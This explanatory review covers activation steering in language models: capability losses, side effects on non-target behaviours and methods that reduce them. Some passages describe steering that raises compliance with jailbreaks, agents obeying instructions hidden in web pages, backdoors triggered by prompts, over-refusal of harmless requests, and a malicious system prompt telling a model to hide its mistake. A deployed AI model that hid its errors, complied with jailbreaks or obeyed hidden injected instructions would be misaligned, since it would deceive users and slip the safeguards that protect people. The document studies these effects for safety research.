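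No model was consistently the safest to steer. Four of Mistral's five settings passed at 1 point, while none of Llama 2's three did. At 3 points, Mistral had the lowest pass rate (8 of 14) and Qwen2.5 had the highest (12 of 14).

### Why the one-point budget fails so often

A setting can fail the 1-point budget without doing any harm. Suppose steering makes a model lose 30 of 1,500 questions that it used to get right and gain 30 that it used to get wrong. Its accuracy hasn't changed, but 60 answers have flipped, and the uncertainty depends on the number of flips:

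margin ≈ 1.96 × √60 / 1,500 ≈ 1.0 percentage point

The lower end of the range is therefore a loss of about 1.0 point, which is slightly over the budget. Under the 3-point budget, a harmless setting would fail in the same way only if about 527 answers flipped.

The way Raj chooses the strength adds to the problem. Taking the strongest effect the budget allows favours strengths close to the limit, and some of those met the budget only because the first set of questions happened to suit them. That luck doesn't carry over to new questions, and a bad result on any one of the three benchmarks is enough to fail. ARC-Challenge also has fewer questions in the final test than in the first, which widens its range slightly.

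Raj acknowledges that the low pass rate at 1 point may partly reflect this uncertainty. About 1,500 questions are too few to guarantee that a loss is that small, so the result doesn't show that 15 of the 24 settings really lose more than a point. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions, so a user with a strict limit would need roughly 6,000 per benchmark to reduce the margin in the example to half a point.

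### Does disruption explain the behavioural change?

Steering might change two-choice answers simply by disturbing the model. Random vectors of the same length barely change the target score, but they may also disturb the model less than learned vectors do. Raj therefore ran two stricter comparisons, each with 20 substitute vectors per setting.

Raj tested two kinds of substitute vector. For the first, Raj randomly swapped the positive and negative labels within training pairs before averaging the differences, which kept the examples and the method but removed the consistent contrast between the two sides. For the second, Raj scaled random vectors until they changed the model's next-token predictions on unrelated prompts about as much as the real vector did, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The average gain in each model was between −0.011 and 0.014 for both kinds of substitute,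 compared with 0.081 to 0.168 for the real vectors. A vector can therefore disrupt a model's predictions about as much as the real one does without changing its behaviour as much.

The vectors with shuffled labels varied widely in their effects, which the averages don't show. The real vector clearly beat them in only 72.5% of settings overall, and in only 53.1% in Llama 3.1. The spread is probably because shuffling sometimes leaves slightly more correctly labelled pairs than reversed ones, or the opposite, and rescaling the vector to full length amplifies the imbalance. These comparisons measured only the target behaviour, so they don't show whether a random vector of the same size would lower MMLU accuracy as much as the real vector does.

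### What the three benchmarks missed

Raj then tested the settings chosen under the 3-point budget on abilities that the budget didn't cover. On 64 school maths problems from GSM8K, where the model writes out its solution, accuracy fell by an average of 10.24 points, but only 14 of the 56 individual cases had a range that excluded zero.

The other 42 cases are weak evidence that steering did no harm. With 64 problems, each answer is worth 1.6 points. If steering flipped 13 answers, the margin of error would be about 11 points, so a real loss of 10 points could look like chance. The average over all the cases is more informative, but every case used the same 64 problems, so a different set might give a somewhat different average.

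Steering raised perplexity on Wikipedia text, which measures prediction rather than fluency, by 6.63% on average. The rank correlation with relative strength was 0.82 for the increase in cross-entropy and 0.57 for the loss on GSM8K. Stronger settings therefore tended to do more damage, even among those that had met the same budget.

Steering sometimes stopped a model from finishing its reply. Raj had four models answer 24 open questions for each of three behaviours, and reran any reply that reached the first length limit with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Even with the higher limit, Llama 3.1 failed to finish 7 of 24 replies when steered away from refusal and 5 of 24 when steered towards hallucination. The other three models always finished. A user would notice this fault at once, but the settings that caused it had stayed within the 3-point budget on all three multiple-choice benchmarks.

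### How far the behavioural gain carries over

A steering setting that reduces general capability is justified only if it improves the behaviour where the user needs it. In free text, steering shifted sycophancy as intended in both directions, but it did not do so for hallucination. Refusal shifted as intended only under negative steering, which lowered its average score on the judge's scale of 0 to 4 from 2.62 to 2.25. Positive steering should have raised the score but lowered it to 2.51.

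The gain from steering can also shrink when the subject changes. Raj built one set of sycophancy vectors from questions about language-technology research and another from political questions, then tested each set on the other subject. The effect was in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases, and its range excluded zero in nine. Vectors with a clear effect on their own subject kept a median of 46.5% of that effect on the other. The same vector is applied at the same strength on both subjects, so there is no reason to expect the loss of general ability to halve as well.

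Hallucination vectors did better on 150 two-choice questions from TruthfulQA. They moved the score 0.035 to 0.092 in the intended direction in seven of eight cases. The exception was Qwen2.5 under negative steering.

Steering with a vector for one behaviour can also change other behaviours. Raj steered at a relative strength of 0.20 at seven depths and measured how steering each behaviour shifted the two-choice scores of the other six. Ignoring the sign, the average shift was about 0.036 at a fractional depth of 0.42 and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other depths. In the three 32-layer models, Raj had chosen a depth of 0.42 for 15 of the 21 combinations of model and behaviour. The layer that gives the best control may therefore also change other behaviours the most.

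A small cosine similarity between two vectors doesn't ensure a small side effect, so comparing them beforehand doesn't replace measuring the spill-over. Across the 1,176 measurements, cosine similarity had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the shift, and only 0.04 when Raj ignored the signs and compared only the sizes.

### Larger losses with feature steering

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger losses with Auto Steer, a commercial tool from Goodfire. The user describes a behaviour in words, and the tool generates examples with and without it, finds sparse autoencoder features that tell them apart, and calculates how much to change each one. The researchers tested 14 behaviours, such as being funny, formal or misleading, on 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject. They asked the models to reason in writing before answering, and GPT-4o-mini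 rated each reply for coherence and for the behaviour, both on a five-point scale.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B, unsteered | Llama 3.1 8B, steered | Llama 3.3 70B, unsteered | Llama 3.3 70B, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 64.1% | 46.3% | 85.5% | 73.4% |
| Coherence | 4.57 | 2.24 | 4.95 | 3.89 |
| Behaviour | 2.78 | 3.34 | 3.09 | 3.57 |

Accuracy fell much more for some target behaviours than for others. In the 8B model, it stayed at about 61% when the target was concise, diplomatic or persuasive writing. Exam answers are already fairly formal and diplomatic, so these behaviours needed little change. Accuracy fell to 33.3% for emotional replies, 32.2% for humorous ones and 24.7%, no better than guessing among four options, for "educational and accessible" ones. The 70B model generally lost less, but steering it towards a motivational style still cut its accuracy to 36.3%.

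Part of the loss in accuracy could come from badly formatted replies. Sprejer and colleagues counted a reply as wrong if it lacked a valid answer tag, and they note that most such replies were incoherent. These replies would be useless to a user too, but the score doesn't separate lost knowledge from an inability to write a coherent reply. More coherent replies were more often correct, with a correlation of 0.30. Sprejer and colleagues take this as a sign that steering disrupts reasoning itself, but hard questions could also make replies both less coherent and less accurate.

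Accuracy did not fall when Sprejer and colleagues asked for the same behaviours in the prompt, so they conclude that the steering lowers accuracy, not the behaviours. This is plausible, but the prompted replies also showed the behaviours less strongly, so the test doesn't rule out that the behaviours themselves lower accuracy. A bigger limitation is that they used only the tool's default strength. A weaker setting might have kept most of the behavioural change with less loss of accuracy, and the default may have suited the 70B model better than the 8B one.

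*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports similar harm from feature steering that targets refusal. The steering made a model more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) but lowered its scores on several benchmarks, even on safe questions unrelated to refusal.

### An early warning from written answers

In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) steered Llama 2 7B Chat to resist harmful requests. They noted that earlier work had measured the damage to general capability on a simplified, multiple-choice version of MMLU, and chose MT-Bench as a more realistic test of an assistant. MT-Bench has 80 questions with follow-ups, on subjects such as maths, coding and role-play, and GPT-4 marks the written answers out of 10.

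They added vectors at every token and at layers 2 to 22, which is a heavy intervention. The attack in the table gives the model the opening of a harmful answer to continue. The table lists strengths as absolute values.

| Strength | Attack success | MT-Bench, original model | MT-Bench, retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 6.53 | 6.63 |
| 0.25 | 88% | 6.24 | not listed |
| 0.5 | 86% | 6.05 | 6.43 |
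| 0.75 | 74% | 4.67 | 5.17 |

The attack figures are for the original model. Its MT-Bench score fell by half a point over the first two steps and by 1.38 points over the third. The third step also produced the largest fall in attack success. Stickland and colleagues say a one-point drop can be roughly equivalent to halving the computation used for a model's initial training.

The last column shows their remedy, KL-then-steer. They first trained the model on ordinary requests while adding steering vectors to it, and penalised any difference between its predictions and those of the original, unsteered model. They then steered the retrained model as usual. The training included few of the requests that steering is meant to affect, which would explain why the vectors still worked on attacks. At a strength of 0.75, the attack succeeded 74% of the time in both models, but the retrained one kept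 half a point more on MT-Bench. It still lost almost a point and a half, and the method changes the model's weights, whereas one attraction of ordinary steering is that it leaves them unchanged.

Stickland and colleagues also tried steering only when a classifier flagged the request as unsafe. Their stronger classifier flagged none of the MT-Bench requests, so steering could not lower the score. Protection was slightly weaker because the classifier missed some attacks.

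### Why other studies find almost no loss

Some experiments find that steering barely reduces general capability, partly because they use low strength. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered models towards evil, the models' MMLU scores fell as strength increased. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites a similar finding by Soo and colleagues that weak steering preserved general ability and stronger steering progressively reduced it.

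The loss can also jump at a threshold. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, steered four models towards longer or shorter reasoning and counted the replies that looped, ran on without end or came back empty. Each model had a range of strengths with few such failures and broke down soon after it. Their vectors have length 1, so dividing the limits of that range by the average length of the residual stream gives the relative strength:

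| Model | Stream length | Range of α with few failures | Relative strength at the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 267.1 | −40 to 40 | 0.15 |
| Mistral 7B | 10.4 | −4 to 4 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 403.3 | −200 to 200 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | −6 to 8 | 0.64 and 0.85 |

The upper limits differ 50-fold in α but only about sixfold in relative strength. Even so, a relative strength that is safe in one model can break another. Accuracy fell more at operating points where more replies failed at the neighbouring strengths. GSM8K accuracy fell by an average of 8 points where under 5% of those replies failed, and by 53 points where at least 30% did.

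### A test that barely registers the push

The measured loss of capability depends on the choice of test as well as the steering strength. Bhandari and Wade first planned to measure general ability with MMLU, reading the model's answer without having it generate text. They steered only the most recent token at each step, and accuracy stayed flat at every strength they tried. When they steered every token of the question instead, accuracy fell from 80% to 36%.

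The flat result follows from how the test works. A multiple-choice answer takes a single step, so the model receives one push, at the last token, while the rest of the question stays undisturbed. In a written solution the model receives a push at every token, and each one can introduce an error that later tokens build on. Suppose, for illustration, that each push has a 0.1% chance of spoiling the answer. The risk is 0.1% for one step, but for a solution of 200 tokens it is

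1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

Real models sometimes correct their own mistakes, and the chance of an error varies from token to token, so the calculation only shows how a negligible loss of accuracy at each step can add up to a serious one.

Raj's results fit this explanation fairly well. Steering began where the model was about to answer, so it probably affected just one step on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, but the whole solution on GSM8K. HellaSwag lies in between, because its score depends on the probability of every token in each possible ending. HellaSwag was often the benchmark closest to the limit in Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. But in Llama 3.1, MMLU was more often the closest, so the number of steered tokens can't fully explain the results.

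In *Ghost Hunt*, a post from November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage to written answers. They tried to use steering to switch off backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger in the prompt. No single intervention worked across a whole family of models without breaking them.

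### When written answers survive and multiple-choice answers don't

Steering doesn't always make written answers much worse. After switching to GSM8K, Bhandari and Wade found that steering sentiment lowered scores by 2 to 5 points in Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. They used the strength that produced a set share of the largest sentiment shift, usually half. Their rules favoured low figures, because they moved to a smaller share if the loss reached 10 points, and would have excluded any run that exceeded the limit at every share. They excluded none, so the result is good evidence that moderate steering of sentiment can cause only a small loss of capability, but we can infer little from it about the loss at the full effect.

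Some of their first scores were also wrong because the program that read the models' final answers had missed some correct ones. A corrected version changed 1,644 scores. A change in how a steered model presents its answer can therefore look like a loss of ability. Compressing Mistral's weights to four bits also lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 54.5% to 36.5% before any steering, so to measure the effect of steering, a user has to compare a steered model with an unsteered copy in the same format.

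Multiple-choice scores can fall sharply when steering covers every token. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* tested this on Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 82.2% on MMLU without steering. At the strengths chosen for use, the model scored 82.1% when the gentlest of three methods steered it towards compassion, and 78.9% when that method steered it towards honesty. With another method, steering towards honesty lowered the score by 16 points. The paper explains that this method pushes any token on the dishonest side of a boundary between honest and dishonest text. In this model even neutral tokens fell on that side, so the method pushed most of an exam question unnecessarily.

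Steering many tokens can still do little harm to performance if the task depends little on those tokens. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) uses steering to stop AI agents from obeying instructions that an attacker has hidden in web pages or files. The method subtracts a vector at every token that the agent's tools return, but doesn't steer the user's request. Across five models with 8 to 106 billion parameters, the agents kept 93% to 100% of their performance on ordinary tasks. The losses were larger on some tasks that required the agent to reason about the steered material.

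## What other behaviours change along with the target?

Steering can change a model's political answers, its manner towards the user or its refusal of harmful requests while leaving its exam scores almost unchanged. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, call it entanglement when an intervention aimed at one behaviour also changes others. Benchmarks such as MMLU aren't designed to detect this. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) therefore argues that evaluations should also measure the behaviours steering is supposed to leave alone, and that a target score at a single strength isn't enough.

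### Overlapping directions

The simplest explanation is geometric. Suppose that activations have two entries, that the direction for formality is v = (1, 0), and that the direction for caution is u = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, so the cosine of the angle between them is v · u = 0.6. A push of length s along v also moves the activation along u by

s · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two directions. A push of 5 towards formality is therefore also a push of 3 towards caution. If the directions were at right angles, the second push would be zero, and if they pointed in roughly opposite ways, steering towards formality would make the model less cautious.

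The obvious remedy is to subtract the overlap from v. The result, v − 0.6u = (0.64, −0.48), has no component along u. Its component along v is also smaller, so the same α gives a push towards formality of only 3.2 instead of 5. The user has to raise α by 56% to restore the original push.

Directions may overlap because a model may represent many more concepts than it has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. A space with 4,096 dimensions, for example, has at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as a cause of entanglement but say they haven't tested it. The examples used to compute a direction can also create overlap, for instance if the formal examples are also more cautious.

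*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) measures side effects as the expected unintended shift towards directions other than the target. In Qwen2.5 14B, this measure had a correlation below −0.9 with accuracy on each of six benchmarks. Stronger steering tends to both increase the shift and lower accuracy, so the correlation doesn't prove that the shift causes the loss of accuracy.

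All of this describes only the layer where the user adds the vector, not what later layers do with the push.

### Anthropic's study of social biases

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was one of the first studies to measure these side effects across many directions. The researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 sparse autoencoder features related to social bias and political ideology. They measured nine kinds of bias with the BBQ question set and used multiple-choice questions to test the model's stance on abortion and immigration.

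The researchers tried steering strengths from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, steering barely affected accuracy on MMLU or PubMedQA, a set of medical questions. Outside that range, accuracy fell sharply. The range was the same for all 29 features, which surprised the researchers.

Side effects appeared even within the range from −5 to 5. Raising a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, while a feature about immigration changed it by only 3.9 points. But features for neutrality and for multiple perspectives tended to reduce all nine kinds of bias, although the neutrality feature may have slightly lowered accuracy on the BBQ benchmark.

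Anthropic concludes that a feature's label is a weak guide to its effects. The researchers chose features based on the texts that activated them, but raising a feature may not produce more of what those texts contain. The gender feature, for example, wasn't necessarily active in texts about age. The study covered 29 features out of millions. It estimated each answer from ten samples, so the smaller differences may be noise. It applied steering to the user's question as well as the model's answer, which may have changed how the model interpreted the question.

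### Side effects across nine areas of safety

*SteeringSafety* extends the test to several steering methods and three open models: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. It covers refusal, two kinds of bias, two kinds of hallucination, social behaviours (such as sycophancy and favouring particular brands), reasoning, honesty, and moral and political judgement, nine areas in all. Siu and colleagues steered the models to refuse less or to show less of one kind of bias or hallucination, then tested the other areas. They used 18 datasets in total.

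They compared CAA with four other methods. Two of these add directions from principal component analysis. The other two, DIM and ACE, remove the part of the activation that lies along a difference of means, and ACE then moves that part to a typical value instead of zero. For each method, the entanglement score is

√(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

taken over the datasets outside the target area. Squaring gives large changes more weight. If three datasets don't move and a fourth moves by 20 points, the score is 10, although the average change is 5. Improvements count as much as losses, because the score measures unintended change rather than harm.

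Social behaviours and moral and political judgement changed most, whatever the target. Their average entanglement was above 10% in Llama and about 5% in the other two models. In the worst case, a social behaviour deteriorated by 76%. Entanglement for reasoning stayed below 2%, but the main reasoning tests were multiple-choice, which can miss damage to written answers.

Some side effects differed between models in size or even direction. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left by up to 28% and Llama's to the right by up to 25%. Suppressing refusal made Llama much worse on tests of explicit bias and everyday morality but barely affected Qwen on either. A side-effect test on one model is therefore little help to someone using another. Side effects depended on the steering method too. In Llama, steering against unsupported facts with one of the principal-component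 methods also reduced contradictions of the supplied text, while steering with CAA made them more common.

Siu and colleagues tested two ways to limit entanglement. The first filtered out any combination of layer and strength that changed next-token predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Without this filter, steering against refusal or hallucination was more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled.

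The second was conditional steering, which applies the vector only if the prompt's activations resemble those of prompts that need it. For refusal, this was as effective as unfiltered steering, with entanglement close to the filtered level. It worked less well for bias, because the bias questions were too similar to ordinary prompts, so the vector was also applied to prompts that didn't need it. Some serious side effects also remained. Conditionally steering Llama to avoid contradicting the supplied text still made it more biased and more willing to comply with harmful requests.

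### Passing two tests and failing a third

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, divide the question of whether steering changes *only* the target into three:

- General specificity: the model stays fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities.
- Control specificity: closely related behaviours that should stay the same do stay the same.
- Robustness specificity: those related behaviours also survive unusual or adversarial prompts.

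The main example is over-refusal, where a model refuses a harmless request, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play, because it resembles a harmful one. Steering should make the model answer such requests but still refuse harmful ones. The table gives percentages before and after difference-of-means steering. A safety model judged whether replies to harmful requests were safe, first for plain requests and then for the same kind of request with a jailbreak added.

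| Model | Harmless requests answered | MMLU accuracy | Safe replies, plain requests | Safe replies, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 → 92 | 55 → 48 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84 → 94 | 62 → 59 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 → 100 | 49 → 50 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63 → 81 | 29 → 29 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

The results of the first two tests look mostly acceptable. The 7-point fall in MMLU wasn't statistically significant, though a test with 500 questions is only weak evidence that no ability was lost. The smaller Llama became somewhat less safe on plain harmful requests. But safety under jailbreaks fell by 15 to 28 points in all four models, and four other steering methods also reduced it in every model.

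Steering a model to answer harmless requests that sound dangerous can also make it comply with jailbreaks, even if it still refuses plain harmful requests. Suppose the model gives each request a score and refuses if the score is below zero. A plain harmful request scores −6. A harmless request that sounds dangerous scores −1, and so does a harmful request disguised by a jailbreak. Steering adds 2 to every score. The plain harmful request is now at −4, so the model still refuses it and steering passes the control test. The other two are both at 1, so the model answers the harmless request, as intended, but also the disguised harmful one. Changing the steering strength can't separate these two requests because they start with the same score, although steering in a different direction might.

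Goyal and Daumé found some evidence for this explanation when they plotted the models' activations in two dimensions. Harmful requests with a jailbreak lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones did. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a two-dimensional plot discards most of the information in an activation. Goyal and Daumé also chose the steering strength by comparing replies to over-refused and plain harmful requests, which can't reveal a problem that appears only with jailbreaks.

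The same pattern appeared in a task unrelated to refusal, where steering was meant to make a model trust a supplied text when it contradicted what the model had learned in training. With difference of means, Llama 3.1 8B followed the supplied text 52% of the time, up from 35%, and its accuracy without any text hardly changed (49% to 48%). But when the text was on a related topic and didn't answer the question, accuracy fell from 46% to 25%. For example, a question about the 1994 basketball championship might come with a sentence about the 1996 winner. The vector seems to have made the model rely more on any supplied text, whether or not it was relevant.

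One attempted remedy was to include harmful requests with refusals among the positive examples, so that the vector wouldn't favour compliance in general. This made little difference, and for difference of means in Llama 3.1 8B, safety under jailbreaks fell by 28 points either way. Another method, partial orthogonalisation, builds one direction for mistaken refusal and one for justified refusal, subtracts some of the overlap from the first, and removes what is left of it from the activations. Safety under jailbreaks fell less than with difference of means in all four models, but still by 9 to 25 points. Goyal and Daumé suggest that users could tune the steering on jailbreak prompts, but warn that this may not protect against new jailbreaks.

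### Harmless traits and harmful requests

Steering can affect refusal even when the target doesn't involve refusal. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, made CAA vectors for nine traits, including openness and sycophancy, and applied them to six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They counted how often each model complied with 100 harmful requests.

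On plain requests, steering usually changed the compliance rate by less than 15 percentage points. When the prompts contained simple jailbreaks, the rate rose by as much as 57 points with some vectors and fell by as much as 50 with others. Steering towards openness or sycophancy generally made the models more compliant, while steering towards cooperation with other AI systems made them less compliant. Vectors that increased refusal of harmful requests could also make a model refuse harmless ones.

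Li, Fastowski and colleagues attribute this to overlap with the refusal direction, which is the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. In five of the six models, the more closely a trait's vector aligned with this direction, the less the model complied under one type of jailbreak (correlations of −0.92 to −0.95 between the cosine and the vector's effect on compliance). The smallest model showed no such link under that jailbreak, but did in the other two conditions. Each correlation is based on only nine vectors.

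General ability seemed mostly unaffected. TriviaQA scores, which measure factual recall, stayed within 4 points of the unsteered model, and most MMLU scores changed little, though one fell by 8.5 points and another rose by 12.3. Some of this stability is uninformative. Gemma's unsteered MMLU score was 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so it had little room to fall. Each of the four Qwen models had the same TriviaQA score, to one decimal place, with and without steering, which suggests that the test was barely sensitive to the steering.

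The researchers then subtracted the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction, as in the two-dimensional example. The change in compliance shrank by only 11% to 25% on average, depending on the model, though it should have disappeared if that overlap were the whole cause. The cosine was therefore much more useful for predicting the side effect than subtracting the overlap was for preventing it. The researchers offer two explanations for the small reduction. Refusal may involve several directions and they removed only one, or later layers may recreate the part they removed.

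### Can a user predict the side effects?

A larger study casts doubt on the cosine even as a predictor. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B towards about 50 behaviours, one at a time, at five strengths that didn't make the text degenerate. A judge model rated every reply for 67 behaviours, including the ones used for steering.

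Between 33% and 50% of the pairs tested showed a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with about 0.007 for random directions in a smaller check. About 64% of the variation was accounted for by one pattern, in which steering tended to make replies either more elaborate or more terse. Many of the apparently separate effects on initiative, examples or explanations may therefore be a single change in how much the model elaborates.

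Cosine similarity accounted for at most 19% of the variation in side effects on behaviours held out of the fit, and the best adjusted version for at most 23%. Raj also found only a weak link between cosine similarity and spill-over between traits. One reason is that cosine similarity is symmetric, while side effects often aren't. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign. Simple geometry also doesn't predict a more extreme case, Hewitt's two vectors whose sum steered an unrelated task.

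The two studies disagree most directly about refusal. In a check on 26 behaviours in Gemma 3 4B, Ong and colleagues found correlations of only 0.01 to 0.24 between a vector's overlap with the refusal direction and its effect on refusal. They conclude that a small overlap doesn't show that steering is safe. The studies may disagree because of the prompts, since Ong and colleagues used borderline requests and no jailbreaks, or because of the choice of model and traits. Nobody has run both tests on the same vectors.

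Ong and colleagues propose a forecast that also takes later layers into account. From ordinary, unsteered text, they learn how activations at the steered layer relate to those a few layers later, and train a detector for each behaviour at the later layer. They then apply the learned relation to the steering vector and check which detectors respond. Among the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, the forecast got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. Plain cosine similarity was right 66% to 75% of the time on the same kind of test, and a matched comparison found no significant difference between the two methods. The forecast has a clearer advantage in coverage, since it also works for behaviours that have no working steering vector.

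The size of a side effect depends mainly on which behaviour is affected rather than which one the user steers. Ranking behaviours by how much they had changed under other steering vectors identified the largest side effects better than the forecast did. This ranking requires some steering experiments first, but it gives the user a list of sensitive behaviours to check whenever the target changes. People still need to check the scores behind such a list. One of the researchers rated replies for 15 of the main behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and the two rankings agreed closely enough to meet the study's own standard for only four.

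## Can the trade-off be improved?

Several newer methods produce more of the target behaviour for the same damage, or reduce the damage without weakening the behaviour. Some steer only certain prompts or tokens, some rotate the activation instead of adding to it, and others build the change into the model's weights. Many of these methods can be combined with steering fewer tokens and removing harmful parts of the steering vector, as SKOP does.

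A fair test compares how much ability is lost when methods have an equal effect on the target behaviour, or compares their effects at an equal loss of ability. Suppose constant steering raises honesty by 50 points and lowers the MMLU score by 10, while a new method raises honesty by 25 points and lowers MMLU by 3. If the effect on honesty is proportional to the steering strength and the MMLU loss is proportional to its square, constant steering at half strength would also raise honesty by 25 points but lower MMLU by only 2.5, so the new method would be no improvement.

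### Steering only some prompts

Constant steering changes every reply, including those that were fine already. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, proposed an early remedy, conditional activation steering (CAST). It uses a second vector, c, that represents a kind of prompt, such as harmful requests:

h ← h + f · αv

Here f is 1 if the activation is similar enough to c and 0 otherwise. In its basic form, the measure of similarity is

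|h · c| / (‖h‖ ‖c‖)

which is the cosine of the angle between h and c with its sign removed. At some layers the prompts of interest score lower than other prompts, so the user also has to choose whether f is 1 above the threshold or below it. Once a prompt meets the condition, the model adds v at every later step.

To build c for harmful requests, Lee and colleagues generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and paired each with a random harmless instruction. They averaged each prompt's activations over all its tokens and took the direction along which the two sets varied most. Users can also combine conditions, for example to refuse both adult content and social stereotypes, or reverse a condition, for example to refuse everything except legal questions.

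Under constant steering with the refusal vector, a small Qwen 1.5 model refused to name two countries that use the euro. With CAST it answered, but wrongly listed the European Union as the first country. When CAST detects a harmful prompt, it steers as strongly as constant steering would, so it can spare harmless prompts without weakening the effect on harmful ones. This depends on detecting the right prompts, which Siu and colleagues found much easier for refusal than for bias.

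CAST does not require training the model, but the user has to search for a threshold, a layer and a direction of comparison. Most of the experiments took less than an hour, and most of that time was spent on this search.

### Setting the strength for each token and layer

CAST treats a prompt just above the threshold and a blatantly harmful one alike. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replace the on-off switch with a gate, g, that can take any value between 0 and 1. Their method (DSAS) works with any steering rule T:

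h ← (1 − g(h)) · h + g(h) · T(h)

If T adds αv, this simplifies to h ← h + g(h)αv. The gate is a logistic regression with its own weights w and bias b at each layer:

g(h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

If w · h + b is 2 for one token and −2 for another, their gates are 0.88 and 0.12. At α = 4, steering adds about 3.5v to the first token's activation and about 0.5v to the second's.

For toxicity, the researchers trained the gate on 32 toxic sentences and 32 ordinary ones. They averaged the activations over each sentence because it is often unclear which words make a sentence toxic. They kept only five principal components because, with thousands of dimensions and so few examples, a classifier could separate the two sets using chance differences between them.

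The ordinary sentences form a control set, which can differ from the examples of the target behaviour. If the target behaviour is refusal, the control set should contain ordinary text rather than refusals, so that the gate learns not to apply steering to ordinary text.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested three models over a wide range of steering strengths. At any given level of toxicity, adding DSAS to a steering method gave higher MMLU accuracy and lower perplexity on Wikipedia text. The table gives the lowest toxicity, in per cent, that each method reached while perplexity rose by at most 5% and MMLU accuracy fell by at most 3% of its original value. LinEAS trains a scale and a shift for each entry of the activation.

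| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| CAA | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| Inference-time intervention | 16.5 | 7.0 | 18.8 |
| Inference-time intervention with DSAS | 11.8 | 3.2 | 13.8 |
| LinEAS | 9.8 | 6.5 | 15.6 |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 4.0 | 2.3 | 12.8 |

DSAS improved all three steering methods in all three models, but CAST did better than two of the three DSAS combinations on Qwen 2.5 7B.

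Wikipedia articles and exam questions contain little toxic language, so DSAS barely steers the model on them. These tests therefore show that DSAS protects text that needs no steering, but not that the steered text is any better. In one demonstration, the researchers steered a model away from bananas. Given the start of a story about an old man in a forest, the model with CAA alone switched to computer programming, while with DSAS it continued the story. But given a sentence about a monkey that loves bananas, the model with CAA and DSAS avoided bananas but wrote nonsense about numbered text files.

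For an activation with 4,096 entries, the gate adds about 8,200 arithmetic operations per token at each steered layer, a tiny fraction of what the layer itself performs.

### Pushing only the tokens on the wrong side

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* decides whether and how far to push each token's activation based on where it lies along the steering direction. The experiments tested whether steering could restore honesty or compassion when a malicious system prompt told the model to hide a mistake it had made or to be cold towards upset users.

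The researchers trained a logistic regression to separate good replies from bad ones, using 50 scenarios for honesty. The regression supplies a direction v̂ of length 1 and a boundary m between the two kinds of reply. A token's position along the direction is ρ = v̂ · h. The paper compares three rules:

- Steer-With-Fixed-Coefficient (SwFC): h ← h + α(μ₊ − μ₋)v̂
- Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP): if ρ < m, h ← h + (μ₊ + ασ₊ − ρ)v̂
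- Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP): if ρ < m, h ← h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average positions of good and bad replies, and σ₊ is the standard deviation for good replies. SwFC is ordinary constant steering. StTP moves every token below the boundary to the same target position. StMP with α = 1 moves a token to its mirror image on the other side of the boundary, and a larger α moves it further.

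For honesty in Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers chose α = 4 for SwFC and StMP and α = 36 for StTP. With invented positions (μ₊ = 1, μ₋ = −1, m = 0 and σ₊ = 0.1), these strengths give the following pushes:

| Token's position ρ | SwFC | StTP | StMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 8 | 4.7 | 0.8 |
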